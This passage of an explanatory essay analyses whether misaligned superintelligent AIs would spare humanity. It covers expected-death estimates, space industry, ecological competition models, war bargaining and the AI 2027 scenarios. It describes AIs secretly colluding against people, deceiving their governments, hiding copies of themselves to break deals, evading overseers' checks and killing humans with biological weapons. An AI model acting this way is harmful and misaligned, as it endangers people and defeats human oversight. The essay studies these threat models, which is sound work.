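The chance of extinction totals about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. Expected deaths are then about half of humanity (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

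Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. The result depends mostly on step 2, which puts the chance that AIs care even slightly at 85 percent. One commenter accepted the structure of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using the commenter's figure raises the chance that industry kills most people from 25 percent to around 90 percent.

Greenblatt gives somewhat more weight to reward than to kindness as an AI's motive for keeping humans alive. An AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having done so. Or it might take part in "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Nobody has evidence that such aliens or trades exist, and the aliens would have to want these particular humans alive, not just happy beings of some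 kind.

There is a little more reason to expect AIs to be kind. Developers train them on human writing and reward them for dealing well with people, so an AI's goals are much more likely to involve people than a randomly chosen object. But some goals that involve people would be harmful, such as making everyone approve of the AI by rewiring their brains.

### AIs in a hurry

Greenblatt describes three situations in which people could die even though the AI slightly preferred to spare them and could do so using few resources.

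In the first, the AI is impatient. The figure of 1 in 66 billion depends on the AI valuing a galaxy colonised in ten billion years as much as one colonised tomorrow. Economists often discount future benefits by about 3 percent a year. An AI that did the same would lose about 1 part in 400 of the value by waiting a month, more than a hundred million times as much. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over, since a takeover takes time, and might prefer a deal with people.

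In the second case, several AIs are racing to build industry and can't agree to slow down. If industry doubles every year, an AI that pauses for a month falls about 6 percent behind its rivals. If it doubles every month, as it might late in an industrial explosion, the same pause leaves the AI with half as much industry as its rivals. An AI that paused alone could then lose the race, even if the same delay would barely set back AIs as a group.

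In the third, the AI never gets round to it. Most people would gladly save a stranger's life for a penny, but few spend their days looking for chances, because looking takes effort. An AI with millions of small wishes might likewise neglect the one about people. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, partly because an AI running a huge industrial expansion could give small tasks proper attention.

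Of the three, the race should worry people most, because it doesn't depend on the AIs having unusual minds. Even if all the AIs in it were patient and mildly kind, they could still be afraid to pause.

### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky's 2024 article *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, disputes a cruder form of the argument that AIs would spare the Earth because they would lose little by it. In this form, made by some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth covers about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for us would lose that share of the Sun's energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about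 $77. Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to give a stranger $77, though he could easily do so.

People also couldn't count on getting sunlight through trade. They would have to make something an AI valued more than whatever it could make with that sunlight itself. Doing useful work may not be enough, since a horse can do useful work and still earn less than the price of its hay. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this result assumes that both continue to exist.

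The gap would also need extra engineering. The Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap, and if the collectors were inside the Earth's orbit and radiated evenly, their waste heat would add about the same amount of energy as infrared. The simple formula for waste heat implies that this doubling would warm the planet by more than 50 °C. A screen that reflected infrared and let visible light through could prevent the warming, and it need not be much wider than the Earth. Building it would be a very small job for an AI able to enclose the Sun, but the AI would have to do it on purpose.

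Yudkowsky also considers whether superintelligences might be content with a few gigawatts. He doubts it, because a company whose AI settled for so little would regard it as a failure and build another. Training AIs on ever harder problems also tends to make them more persistent. These are good reasons to expect at least one very ambitious AI, unless governments stop companies from building it. They are weaker evidence that the AI would want the last half-billionth of the sunlight more than it wanted anything to do with people.

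Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agree on the logic. Both think an AI would not spare people merely because doing so takes few resources, and that the outcome depends on whether it wants to spare them. Yudkowsky argues that even if Arnault gave away all his money at random, $77 at a time, he would probably never fund any particular cause chosen in advance. The analogy holds for a random cause but fits humans less well, because they created the AI.

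### A slight wish and a whole galaxy

Another objection accepts that the AI cares a little about people but denies that it would therefore give up a small share of its resources for them. Of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach, a month's delay would lose about a third of one, or tens of billions of stars. An AI that preferred people to a few extra stars, but a billion extra stars to people, would not wait, even though those stars were a minute share of its resources. Similarly, a shopper who likes peaches much more than apples buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples.

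Greenblatt answers that there are different ways to care. An AI that judged only the final arrangement of matter would take the extra galaxy. But most people, including those who try to do the most good overall, would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, because they treat beings who already exist as having a claim not to be killed. He thinks AIs could quite naturally pick up a weak form of this attitude, though it's far from certain.

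Soares's worry about imitations applies even to an AI that sets aside a share of its resources for people. A weak preference for "something like humans" might be best satisfied by beings that are easier to please, take up less room or praise the AI more often. It would be safest for an AI to care about what existing people want for themselves. Such care is more specific than general warmth towards humanity, and nobody has shown that training reliably produces it.

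### Would people fight back?

John Clark Levin, who writes on AI risk, objects to Greenblatt's estimates for a different reason. In many of Greenblatt's scenarios, an AI kills a large share of humanity as a by-product of industry and leaves the rest alive. Levin thinks this is very unlikely, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately. He argues that either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat.

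Levin therefore expects either few people or almost everyone to die, and compares this to air accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that only half the passengers survive. Levin estimates a 29 percent chance that people die out or that only a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If an AI takes over, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

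Levin's objection is strongest before an AI has complete control. After that, according to Christiano, an AI could use far less than a trillionth of its resources and have almost nothing to fear from people. Greenblatt's estimates for industry assume that an AI already has complete control. But an AI could start ruining the land or the air much earlier, while people still had armies, and their resistance would then give it a new reason to kill them. An AI that expected this might do better to leave human habitat alone until its own position was secure.

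### Keeping people without keeping the Earth

An AI could keep people alive without keeping the Earth habitable, by building sealed shelters, moving everyone inside and then letting the oceans boil. According to Redwood Research, preserving the Earth would take the most resources, keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer, and storing them as "uploads" (copies of their minds on computers) would take the fewest, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it even after thinking it over, as many people surely would.

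The table gives Greenblatt's estimates of the delay and converts them into shares of the reachable universe.

| What the AI preserves | Probable delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|---|
| People, in shelters | Under a month | Under 1 in 66 billion |
| The Earth as a living planet | Under a year, or three at most | Under 1 in 5.5 billion, or 1 in 1.8 billion at most |

Shelters would need far more power than the people inside them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive. But that figure leaves out the energy needed to grow food. Crops under electric lamps turn only about 1 or 2 percent of the electricity into something people can eat, so feeding 8 billion people would take roughly 40 to 80 terawatts, at least twice all present human energy use. This would be trivial for an AI with a Dyson sphere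 but a heavy burden for one whose industry had only just outgrown ours. The second AI might use fewer resources by keeping some farmland and a working climate.

So an AI might keep humanity alive without keeping the Earth habitable. An AI with a weak preference for keeping people alive, and no interest in how they live, would choose the shelters. To leave the Earth with forests and fish, it would have to care about nature itself or about what people want, and care enough to wait several times as long.

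### Computers in orbit

Machines might not need the Earth. Nearly all the matter and energy within four light-years is in the Sun, which *On Eating the Sun* calls the most "nutritious" thing nearby for anyone who wants to make computers. The Earth has about 1/333,000 of the Sun's mass. Satellites also need no farmland or river water. Travis Beals of Google made a similar point about today's AI, saying that computing in space "minimizes impact on terrestrial resources" (quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Google's Project Suncatcher*).

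Companies are starting to try putting data centres in space. Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 solar-powered satellites that fly within a kilometre of the cluster's centre and exchange data by laser. Google plans to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. They will test, among other things, whether the chips can shed their heat into space, according to ISS Tracker's *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thinks such data centres will seem fairly normal in "a decade or so", Quartz (2026) reports.

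On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which the company calls Starmind. The deadlines are one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Each will be 70 to 75 metres across (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Nvidia has built a 72-processor computer for them, which is due to launch in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*).

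If each of the million satellites used 120 kilowatts, as much as a 2024-generation Nvidia rack, the fleet would draw 120 gigawatts. That is a little over twice the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. SpaceX has larger ambitions. Its application mentions the Kardashev scale, and an FCC notice explains that a Type II civilisation on that scale uses the entire output of its star.

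### Launch and cooling

Launch prices will largely determine how soon any of this makes commercial sense. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses Elon Musk's figure of 10,000 tons of satellites for each gigawatt. Launching them at $200 a kilogram would cost about $2 billion, compared with the tens of billions that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs on the ground. At today's prices of roughly $1,500 to $4,000 a kilogram, it would cost $15 billion to $40 billion. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. That depends heavily on SpaceX's Starship rocket, which was still making test flights in mid-November (photograph in Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

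Cooling computers in orbit is harder than the coldness of space suggests, because there is no air or water to carry heat away and a satellite can only radiate it. A flat panel at 60 °C radiates about 1,250 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a gigawatt of computing needs at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiator. It also needs about 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by combining solar cells, chips and radiator in a single panel.

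Low orbit would solve only part of the planet's heat problem. From 500 kilometres up, the Earth fills nearly a third of the sky, so a large share of a satellite's waste heat would reach it unless engineers pointed the radiators elsewhere. This wouldn't matter for a fleet of Starmind's size, but it would for a fleet thousands of times larger. An industry growing without limit would have to move further out.

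Machines in orbit would still depend on factories on Earth. Google aims for its chips to last five years in space. If Starmind's satellites lasted as long, SpaceX would have to replace about 550 of them every day, with chips from the same factories that supply data centres on land. Dent (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data centers* that experts have doubts about the whole idea. Astronomers object that the satellites will spoil the night sky, and others worry about collisions and about how satellites affect the upper atmosphere when they burn up. The FCC said that harm to astronomy or the environment was outside its authority.

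These projects show that some of AI's growth could move off the planet for ordinary commercial reasons. They are little evidence of whether machines could keep running in space without the Earth, which would also require mines and chip factories there.

### Would some machines always stay?

In the debate with Ellen over whether self-maintaining machinery must wipe people out, Mitchell Porter argued that machines have the rest of the solar system to work with. Porter added that if parents can toilet-train a child, it's unclear why nobody could persuade a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth.

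Ellen replied that this was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island, because a population has no single will. Some machines might leave, but others would stay because staying takes fewer resources and lets them multiply faster. Ellen thinks that if some stayed for a few more decades, that would be enough to end human civilisation. She adds that the machines would no longer depend on people the way the child depends on its parents.

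Ellen is probably right that some machines would stay, but people could live with machines on the Earth if something limited the machines' numbers and pollution. Populations can sometimes agree to such limits. Governments have banned mining in Antarctica since 1998 and the ban has held, though it helps that mining there would be very expensive. Machines established in space would have far more power than the few that stayed behind, and could enforce the limits if they chose to.

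They would also have less reason to want the Earth's materials if they already had mines on the Moon and the asteroids. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, about 22 times as much energy as lifting it out of the Moon's.

Getting to space is the difficult part, because all the factories are on the Earth now. Industry would have to grow here first, and an AI in a race would be tempted to take whatever was closest. Greenblatt estimates that sparing the Earth would delay an AI by about a year, and by three at most, but this assumes that the AI can start building elsewhere fairly quickly, for example on the Moon and then Mercury. If making chips in space took decades to master, the delay would be longer. Even a 30-year delay would lose a patient AI only about 1 part in 180 million of the reachable universe, but few AIs with a serious rival could risk waiting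 that long.

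## Would shared needs make AIs allies or rivals?

AIs that need the same chips, land and electricity have a reason to compete for them. If people could switch off all AIs, the AIs would also have a reason to help one another, but that reason would come from human power over them, not from their shared needs. Rivalry would not protect human habitat, because AIs could ruin it without cooperating.

### Twenty superintelligences and an off switch

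In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a post that people could safely use several superintelligent systems at once. For example, some would propose plans and others would look for flaws in them. The approach works only if the systems don't collude, so Drexler suggested ways to make collusion harder, such as training them differently, giving them opposing roles and limiting communication between them.

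Yudkowsky replied that twenty entities much smarter than people would see that they could all do better by cooperating with one another, and would find a way to do it. Drexler thought this was far too vague a reason to dismiss a promising approach. Drexler claimed only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that failed did not refute him.

Two AIs with different goals can both gain by cooperating against people, as long as people can switch them both off. Suppose control of the future is worth 1 to each AI, and anything else is worth 0. If the AIs refuse to cooperate and people switch them both off, each gets 0. If they defeat people together and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. In a long argument about this question, one commenter said that two AIs that each wanted to rebuild the universe in their own way were in a zero-sum game, where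 one side's gain is always the other's loss. That is wrong here, because both AIs gain by defeating people. They would gain nothing only if their goals were exact opposites, so that a rival's victory was worth −1. The coin toss would then be worth 0, the same as being switched off.

The commenter's better objection was that either AI could instead ally with people against the other. To an AI with its own goals, people are another party to bargain with, so anyone who predicts that AIs will side with each other against people has to identify some further difference between people and other AIs. The commenter also expected at least a few AIs to care somewhat about people, and thought these would tend to cooperate. If one wanted to keep people alive but with less pleasure, and another wanted them alive with more, the natural compromise would be to keep people alive and leave their pleasure unchanged.

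Yudkowsky answered that AIs could predict one another's reasoning well enough to rely on one another's promises, while people could not tell whether an AI meant to keep its word. Another possible difference is that only people control the off switch. But this could also divide the AIs, because people could promise to spare any AI that exposed a conspiracy. Neither difference depends on machines' physical needs.

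### Do physical needs draw the line?

All AIs run on hardware that needs no food or oxygen, so they might all favour conditions that people could not survive. Whether this gives them a reason to unite depends on whether they can all share the benefit at once.

AIs that need the same chips, electricity or land have to compete for them. Suppose an AI has to divide a desert and some farmland with either people or another AI. The desert is worth 8 to any AI and 1 to people, while the farmland is worth 4 to any AI and 10 to people. If the AI divides the land with people, it can take the desert and get 8, leaving people the farmland, worth 10 to them. If it shares both regions equally with another AI, it gets only 6. People are the better partner because they need different things. But an AI that could take everything would get 12, so this gives it a reason to bargain with people only while they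 can defend their share.

AIs would not need to compete for a suitable atmosphere or climate, because one AI's use of dry air leaves just as much for the others. If all hardware lasted longer without oxygen, removing it from the atmosphere would benefit every AI and suffocate people. This is the clearest case in which physical needs would put all AIs on one side and people on the other. However, AIs could get the same benefit far more easily by sealing their buildings, so they would have less to gain from changing the air or climate than from other changes, even though this is where their needs agree most.

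Pollution laws are a more realistic example. Every AI that built power plants might save money, possibly a lot, if these laws were weaker. But the plants' human owners and many of their customers would also save money, so this conflict would not neatly divide AIs from people.

### A model from ecology

Ecologists use a simple model to study what happens when two populations draw on the same resources. It is named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed it in the 1920s. The competition equations are

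dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁) / K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and r₁ and r₂ are how fast each grows when there is plenty of room. K₁ and K₂ are their capacities, the sizes they would each reach alone. a₁₂ and a₂₁ measure niche overlap, or how much the populations draw on the same resources. If a₁₂ is 1, an extra member of population 2 slows the growth of population 1 as much as an extra member of population 1 would. If a₁₂ is 0, population 2 has no effect on population 1.

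Suppose two AI populations, measured by the compute they run on, need exactly the same resources and have capacities of 100 and 110. Once their combined size passes 100, the population with the lower capacity shrinks while the other keeps growing. Eventually the population with the higher capacity reaches 110 and the other disappears, even though their capacities are close and neither attacks the other.

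Living things that need the same food can become rivals. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature, in glass tubes. When two species that did well separately had to share the same food, one died out within weeks. A different pair survived together because one of them fed mainly at the bottom of the tube.

People and AIs overlap much less. Suppose the overlap is 0.2 in the equation for people and 0.1 in the equation for AIs, so that each unit of AI holds people back a fifth as much as another unit of people would. If P is the number of people at which both populations stop changing,

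P = (people's capacity − 0.2 × AI capacity) / (1 − 0.2 × 0.1)

If both capacities are 100, P is 80 / 0.98, or about 82, and the AI population settles at about 92. Both populations are slightly smaller than they would be alone, but they coexist. The next table shows what happens if people's capacity stays at 100 and the AIs' capacity grows.

| AI capacity | People | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 92 |
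| 300 | 41 | 296 |
| 400 | 20 | 398 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 |

The case of the two competing AI populations supports the view that AIs would be rivals before they were allies, because nothing else on Earth would need quite the same things. But people can lose everything to AIs that barely compete with them, if there are enough AIs. Increasing AI capacity from 100 to 500 takes fewer than two and a half doublings.

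Competition between AIs would not save people in this model, because the winner takes over the loser's resources. Partial competition could be slightly worse for people. If the two AI populations' needs overlapped by 0.8 instead of completely, then without people they would settle at about 33 and 83. Their total of about 117 is more than either could reach alone, because each uses some resources the other doesn't.

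The model's numbers are invented, and its populations can't trade, make treaties, fight or plan. It treats capacities as fixed, although an AI that built a power station could raise its own capacity and those of its customers. It also omits pollution, which could reduce the number of people the Earth can support even without competition for resources. Today more people generally means more customers and workers for the AI industry, so the overlap in the equation for AIs should be negative, not positive as in the model. The model describes a later economy in which machines no longer gain from having people around.

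### Who would pay to change the planet?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to act on an interest that all their members share. Suppose ten AIs own solar farms in one region, and thinning the clouds above it would be worth 5 to each of them. The project would cost 20 and bring them 50 in total, so they share an interest in it. But an AI that paid for it alone would spend 20 to gain 5.

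If all ten contributed equally, each would put in 2 and get back 5, a net gain of 3. But each would gain the full 5 if the other nine covered its share. If enough of them wait for the others to contribute, the clouds stay. Shared physical needs are not enough to prevent this, because every AI can want clearer skies and still want the others to do the clearing.

Groups sometimes overcome the problem. An AI with much larger solar farms might gain 25 from clearer skies and contribute the whole 20 itself, while the others benefit without contributing. Small groups can more easily see who has contributed, and a group of any size can reward members who contribute or punish those who don't. Olson's problem is therefore weakest where a few AIs control most of the compute.

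The free-rider problem may disappear altogether if the AIs are copies of one model. If all ten want the same outcome and don't care which copy brings it about, each will compare the full benefit of 50 with the cost of 20, and any of them will be willing to pay. But copies don't always have the same interests. If each cares only about finishing its own task, two copies could want the same chips for different jobs.

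### Damage that needs no agreement

Most of the harm that machines might do to human habitat would be a by-product of what each AI built for itself, not of a shared project like the clouds. Suppose each of the ten AIs can build a gas plant that costs 3 and gives it electricity worth 5. Each gains 2 by building, whatever the others do, so all ten build. The smoke could ruin nearby farmland even if the AIs never met, planned together or trusted one another.

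Poor cooperation could make the damage worse. Suppose each of the ten AIs loses 0.5 to extra cooling for every plant built. An AI that builds a plant still has a net gain of 1.5, so all ten will build one. But each AI then gains 2 from its own plant and loses 5 to the heat from all ten, which leaves it 3 worse off than if nobody had built. AIs that would all prefer a cool planet could overheat it because none of them could trust the others to stop.

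In that case, an agreement among AIs would help people too, though not with pollution that hurts only living things.

### Why AIs and people might fight anyway

AIs that acted together would not necessarily attack people, since wars destroy things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses a standard model from political science to ask when the two sides would fight anyway.

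In the model, two sides divide a pot of resources. If they go to war, the winner gets the whole pot except for a share d that the fighting destroys, so a side that wins with probability p can expect p × (1 − d) from war. Suppose the AIs have a 30 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the pot. The AIs can expect 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent of the pot, and people can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent. Any deal that gives the AIs between 24 and 44 percent is better for both sides than fighting.

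Goldstein gives several reasons why AIs and people might fight anyway. One is that they may disagree about who would win. If the AIs put their own chances at 60 percent and people put theirs at 80 percent, the AIs will demand at least 48 percent of the pot and people at least 64 percent. No deal can satisfy both, because the demands add up to 112 percent. Such disagreements are likely because no AI has ever fought a war against people, and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how it would do. People may also be overconfident because they assume AIs will always obey.

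The two sides may also not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose both agree that the AIs' chance of winning will rise from 30 to 80 percent as they improve. The AIs could then insist on at least 64 percent of the pot, leaving people with 36 percent at most. People who expected this might prefer to fight now, while they could expect 56 percent. Israel similarly bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from becoming a more dangerous opponent. Compromise is especially hard when the dispute is over power itself. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people who let an AI improve itself would face a stronger opponent.

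Not needing food or air gives AIs little reason to start a war with people, but it could make a war much worse for human habitat. Armies often spare farms and cities partly because they want the enemy to spare theirs. The economist Schelling argued that such restraint relies on obvious limits that both sides can recognise and respect. AIs might have no farms, civilians or cities to protect, and biological weapons would not harm their hardware. People would then have less to threaten in return if AIs poisoned farmland. Data centres inside cities would also be hard to bomb without killing the people around them.

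The model applies to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much stronger AIs would have little to fear from a war, and people would have little to bargain with. The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. A commenter on the online summary, also called *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, objected that neither AIs nor people were likely to be united. Goldstein replied that the paper discusses this problem without resolving it, and that what matters is whether one AI, or several acting together, could become powerful enough to compete with states.

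The paper suggests that AIs might build up to this by first striking at companies that use AI workers, then pooling money for research, voting on common decisions and eventually paying for a police force to protect one another. Even without a government, scattered AIs might fight a guerrilla war. To make this harder, Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs, so that they have trouble coordinating, and giving them legal rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries.

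The same obstacles to peace would weaken an alliance among AIs. Rival AIs might misjudge one another's strength, and one that expected to improve quickly would have trouble promising not to turn on its partners. AIs would have one advantage over people, though, because both sides would have data centres to lose and could agree to spare each other's.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a law professor, argues that powerful AIs with their own goals would probably not destroy or subjugate people, because powerful creatures with conflicting aims usually settle into some other relationship. They may help each other, which biologists call mutualism. They may avoid conflict, or one may ignore the other.

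Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves catch more rodents near the monkeys. People could wipe out many kinds of bees but benefit from the crops they pollinate. Most people never think about plankton, and although people and jellyfish can hurt each other, swimmers usually move away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them.

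Brennan-Marquez also points out that a more capable AI could kill people more easily, but could also trade with them or avoid them more easily. We can't predict from its ability alone which it would choose. An AI that wanted a rare orchid, for example, could build robots to search for it or pay people who already knew where to look.

However, the examples are weak evidence about human habitat. Any count of today's relationships leaves out the species that people have already wiped out. Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can be destructive, as it has been for many rainforest animals and plants. People now farm nearly half of the world's habitable land but have so far had little reason to build on the open ocean, which has helped plankton. An industry that wanted to cover land with solar panels would put people in a position more like that of the rainforest animals than that of plankton.

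Mutualism protects a habitat only if the species providing the benefit needs that habitat to do its work. An AI that wanted human workers would have a reason to keep them fed, but it might do this indoors, without preserving the environment outside. Avoidance works best when there is somewhere else to go. AIs could avoid people by moving to deserts or into space, but people could not move to another planet if the AIs stayed.

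### Would AIs keep to the law?

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, thinks it is a mistake to imagine a billion copies of a future model as a single force. To overthrow a government, they would have to organise, avoid detection and hold on to power, and human plotters often fail at each of these. The copies would also belong to different owners and do different jobs. Barnett expects some AIs to coordinate much better than people can, but sees no particular reason for them all to coordinate against humanity.

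In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett compares AIs to genetically engineered people who are cleverer than everyone else. He would expect most such people to work within existing institutions rather than overthrow the government. AIs might do the same and get rich by selling their work. They would also gain less from killing people who were too weak to threaten them.

Barnett adds that AIs would have a selfish reason to respect people's property. Newer models will eventually overtake every AI, so an AI that helped to rob the weak today could be robbed later. Younger workers could confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, but they usually don't, partly because they expect to be old one day. If this is right, a typical conflict might set some AIs and people against other AIs and people, much as wars and lawsuits divide people now.

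A critic of Barnett's view replied that people would eventually have almost nothing to trade and no way to fight back, and that AIs might gain more from mining cities for raw materials than from human work. Barnett answered that people could still live on what they owned, as pensioners do. But AIs could need a stable system of property among themselves and still exclude people from it, as European settlers often excluded the peoples whose land they took.

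Barnett's argument is strongest against the idea that AIs would unite merely because they are all machines. It gives less reason to think human habitat would be safe, since AIs could lawfully outbid farmers for land.

### The best case for an alliance

Rivals often unite against someone who threatens them all. In 1954, cigarette companies that competed fiercely for smokers jointly set up a research committee to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking caused cancer. They didn't have to like one another or stop competing to do this. A few firms could afford the cost, and all of them would lose if people stopped smoking.

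AIs might have reason to ally if people planned to shut them down, retrain them or ration their electricity. Electricity would then matter to the alliance because people controlled the supply, not because AIs needed to change the Earth to get more. Each AI would still have to decide whether it was safer to join the others or to report them.

In a discussion of *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post about the economist Robin Hanson's doubts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AIs would probably find it safer to join forces. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, noted that European powers kept fighting each other while they divided much of the world into colonies. In 1884 and 1885, for example, European governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, without any African rulers present. European powers also made alliances with local peoples, who often lost their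 land anyway. This history is a good answer to the claim that rivalry among the strong, or alliances between strong and weak, will protect the weak.

The history helps less in predicting who would ally with whom. Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. In his view, they would start out as part of human society, each serving particular people. Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island whose people hire European servants and craftsmen but are forbidden to learn European skills. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run nearly everything. Kokotajlo thinks the islanders would lose control long before that, even though every European had come to work for them. The story illustrates how dependence on more capable servants could become dangerous, but it assumes that the Europeans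 would act together, which is what Hanson doubted.

### Could AIs trust one another?

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect AIs to coordinate better than people do. Human societies have become better at coordinating over time but are still far from perfect at it, so there is room for improvement. People have also organised successful coups, so slightly more capable AIs probably could too. AIs might be able to inspect one another's code, which would make it much harder to lie about their intentions.

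*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares that last idea to two people building trust by exchanging brain scans. An AI can't tell what another model will do just by having its file. It could run a copy of the model in a test environment, but the copy might realise this and behave itself. Similar training might give AIs similar aims, but people are also very similar and still fight.

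Better tools for reading AIs might solve this problem by letting one AI reliably check whether another meant to keep a promise. But people could probably use the same tools to check whether their AIs were plotting. Cruder methods have a similar weakness, since a person could pretend to be an AI and answer an invitation to conspire. The AIs would gain an advantage if they understood the tools much better than their overseers did, or if the overseers relied on one of the conspirators to run the checks.

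### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes an alliance between two AIs. By 2028 an American company's AI, Agent-5, and a rival Chinese AI have different goals, and neither cares about people. They secretly agree to support each other's interests against humanity. Each then persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both governments give the AIs more factories and robots.

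In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, called Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, though people believe it will serve America and China. The replacement is gradual, which makes cheating risky. If an AI breaks the deal when 30 percent of its country's AI hardware already runs the successor, it has to fight that 30 percent at home as well as its rival abroad.

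After the two AIs ally, the robot economy fills its special zones and much of the ocean, and grows too fast to avoid pollution. In 2030 it spreads factories and solar panels over prairies and icecaps. After about three months, the remaining people are too much in the way, and Consensus-1, the two AIs' successor, kills them with biological weapons. The AIs' shared need for land and electricity explains this ending much better than it explains the alliance, because the two AIs ally to avoid fighting each other, while Consensus-1 kills partly to get the land people were using.

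Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that the AIs could make such a deal. Agent-5 is much more capable than its rival, which could not easily tell whether the successor was a trick. An AI's values are also spread throughout its network, and nobody knows how to extract them and combine them with another's. Working this out might take years, during which the AIs' human overseers could become suspicious.

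Gatlen suggests a simpler deal. Suppose a fight would have a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10 percent chance of its rival winning. They could instead hold a lottery that doubles each AI's chance of taking control, to 80 percent for Agent-5 and 20 percent for its rival, with the loser deleting itself. But the loser would have a strong reason to hide a copy of itself, and there is no stronger party to make it keep its word.

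### An alliance that leaves the Earth alone

AI Futures Project later explored a world with more competitors, in which one leading AI remains loyal to people. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, join forces because each is too weak to seize power alone. At first, this dependence keeps them from cheating each other. They gain influence over several countries' weapons but estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, so they offer a bargain to Elara-3, the AI that works for the United States.

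Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The misaligned AIs care little about the Earth and agree to leave it alone. Governments shut down about 90 percent of AI compute for several months and inspect what remains, to keep anyone from gaining a decisive advantage before the deal takes effect. A jointly designed AI then enforces the agreement.

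Both scenarios include an alliance between AIs that don't care about people, and the AIs in both run on much the same hardware. People keep the Earth in the second scenario mainly because they have a capable AI on their side and because the other two AIs would probably lose a war. In *AI 2027*, nobody represents people when the AIs divide the future.
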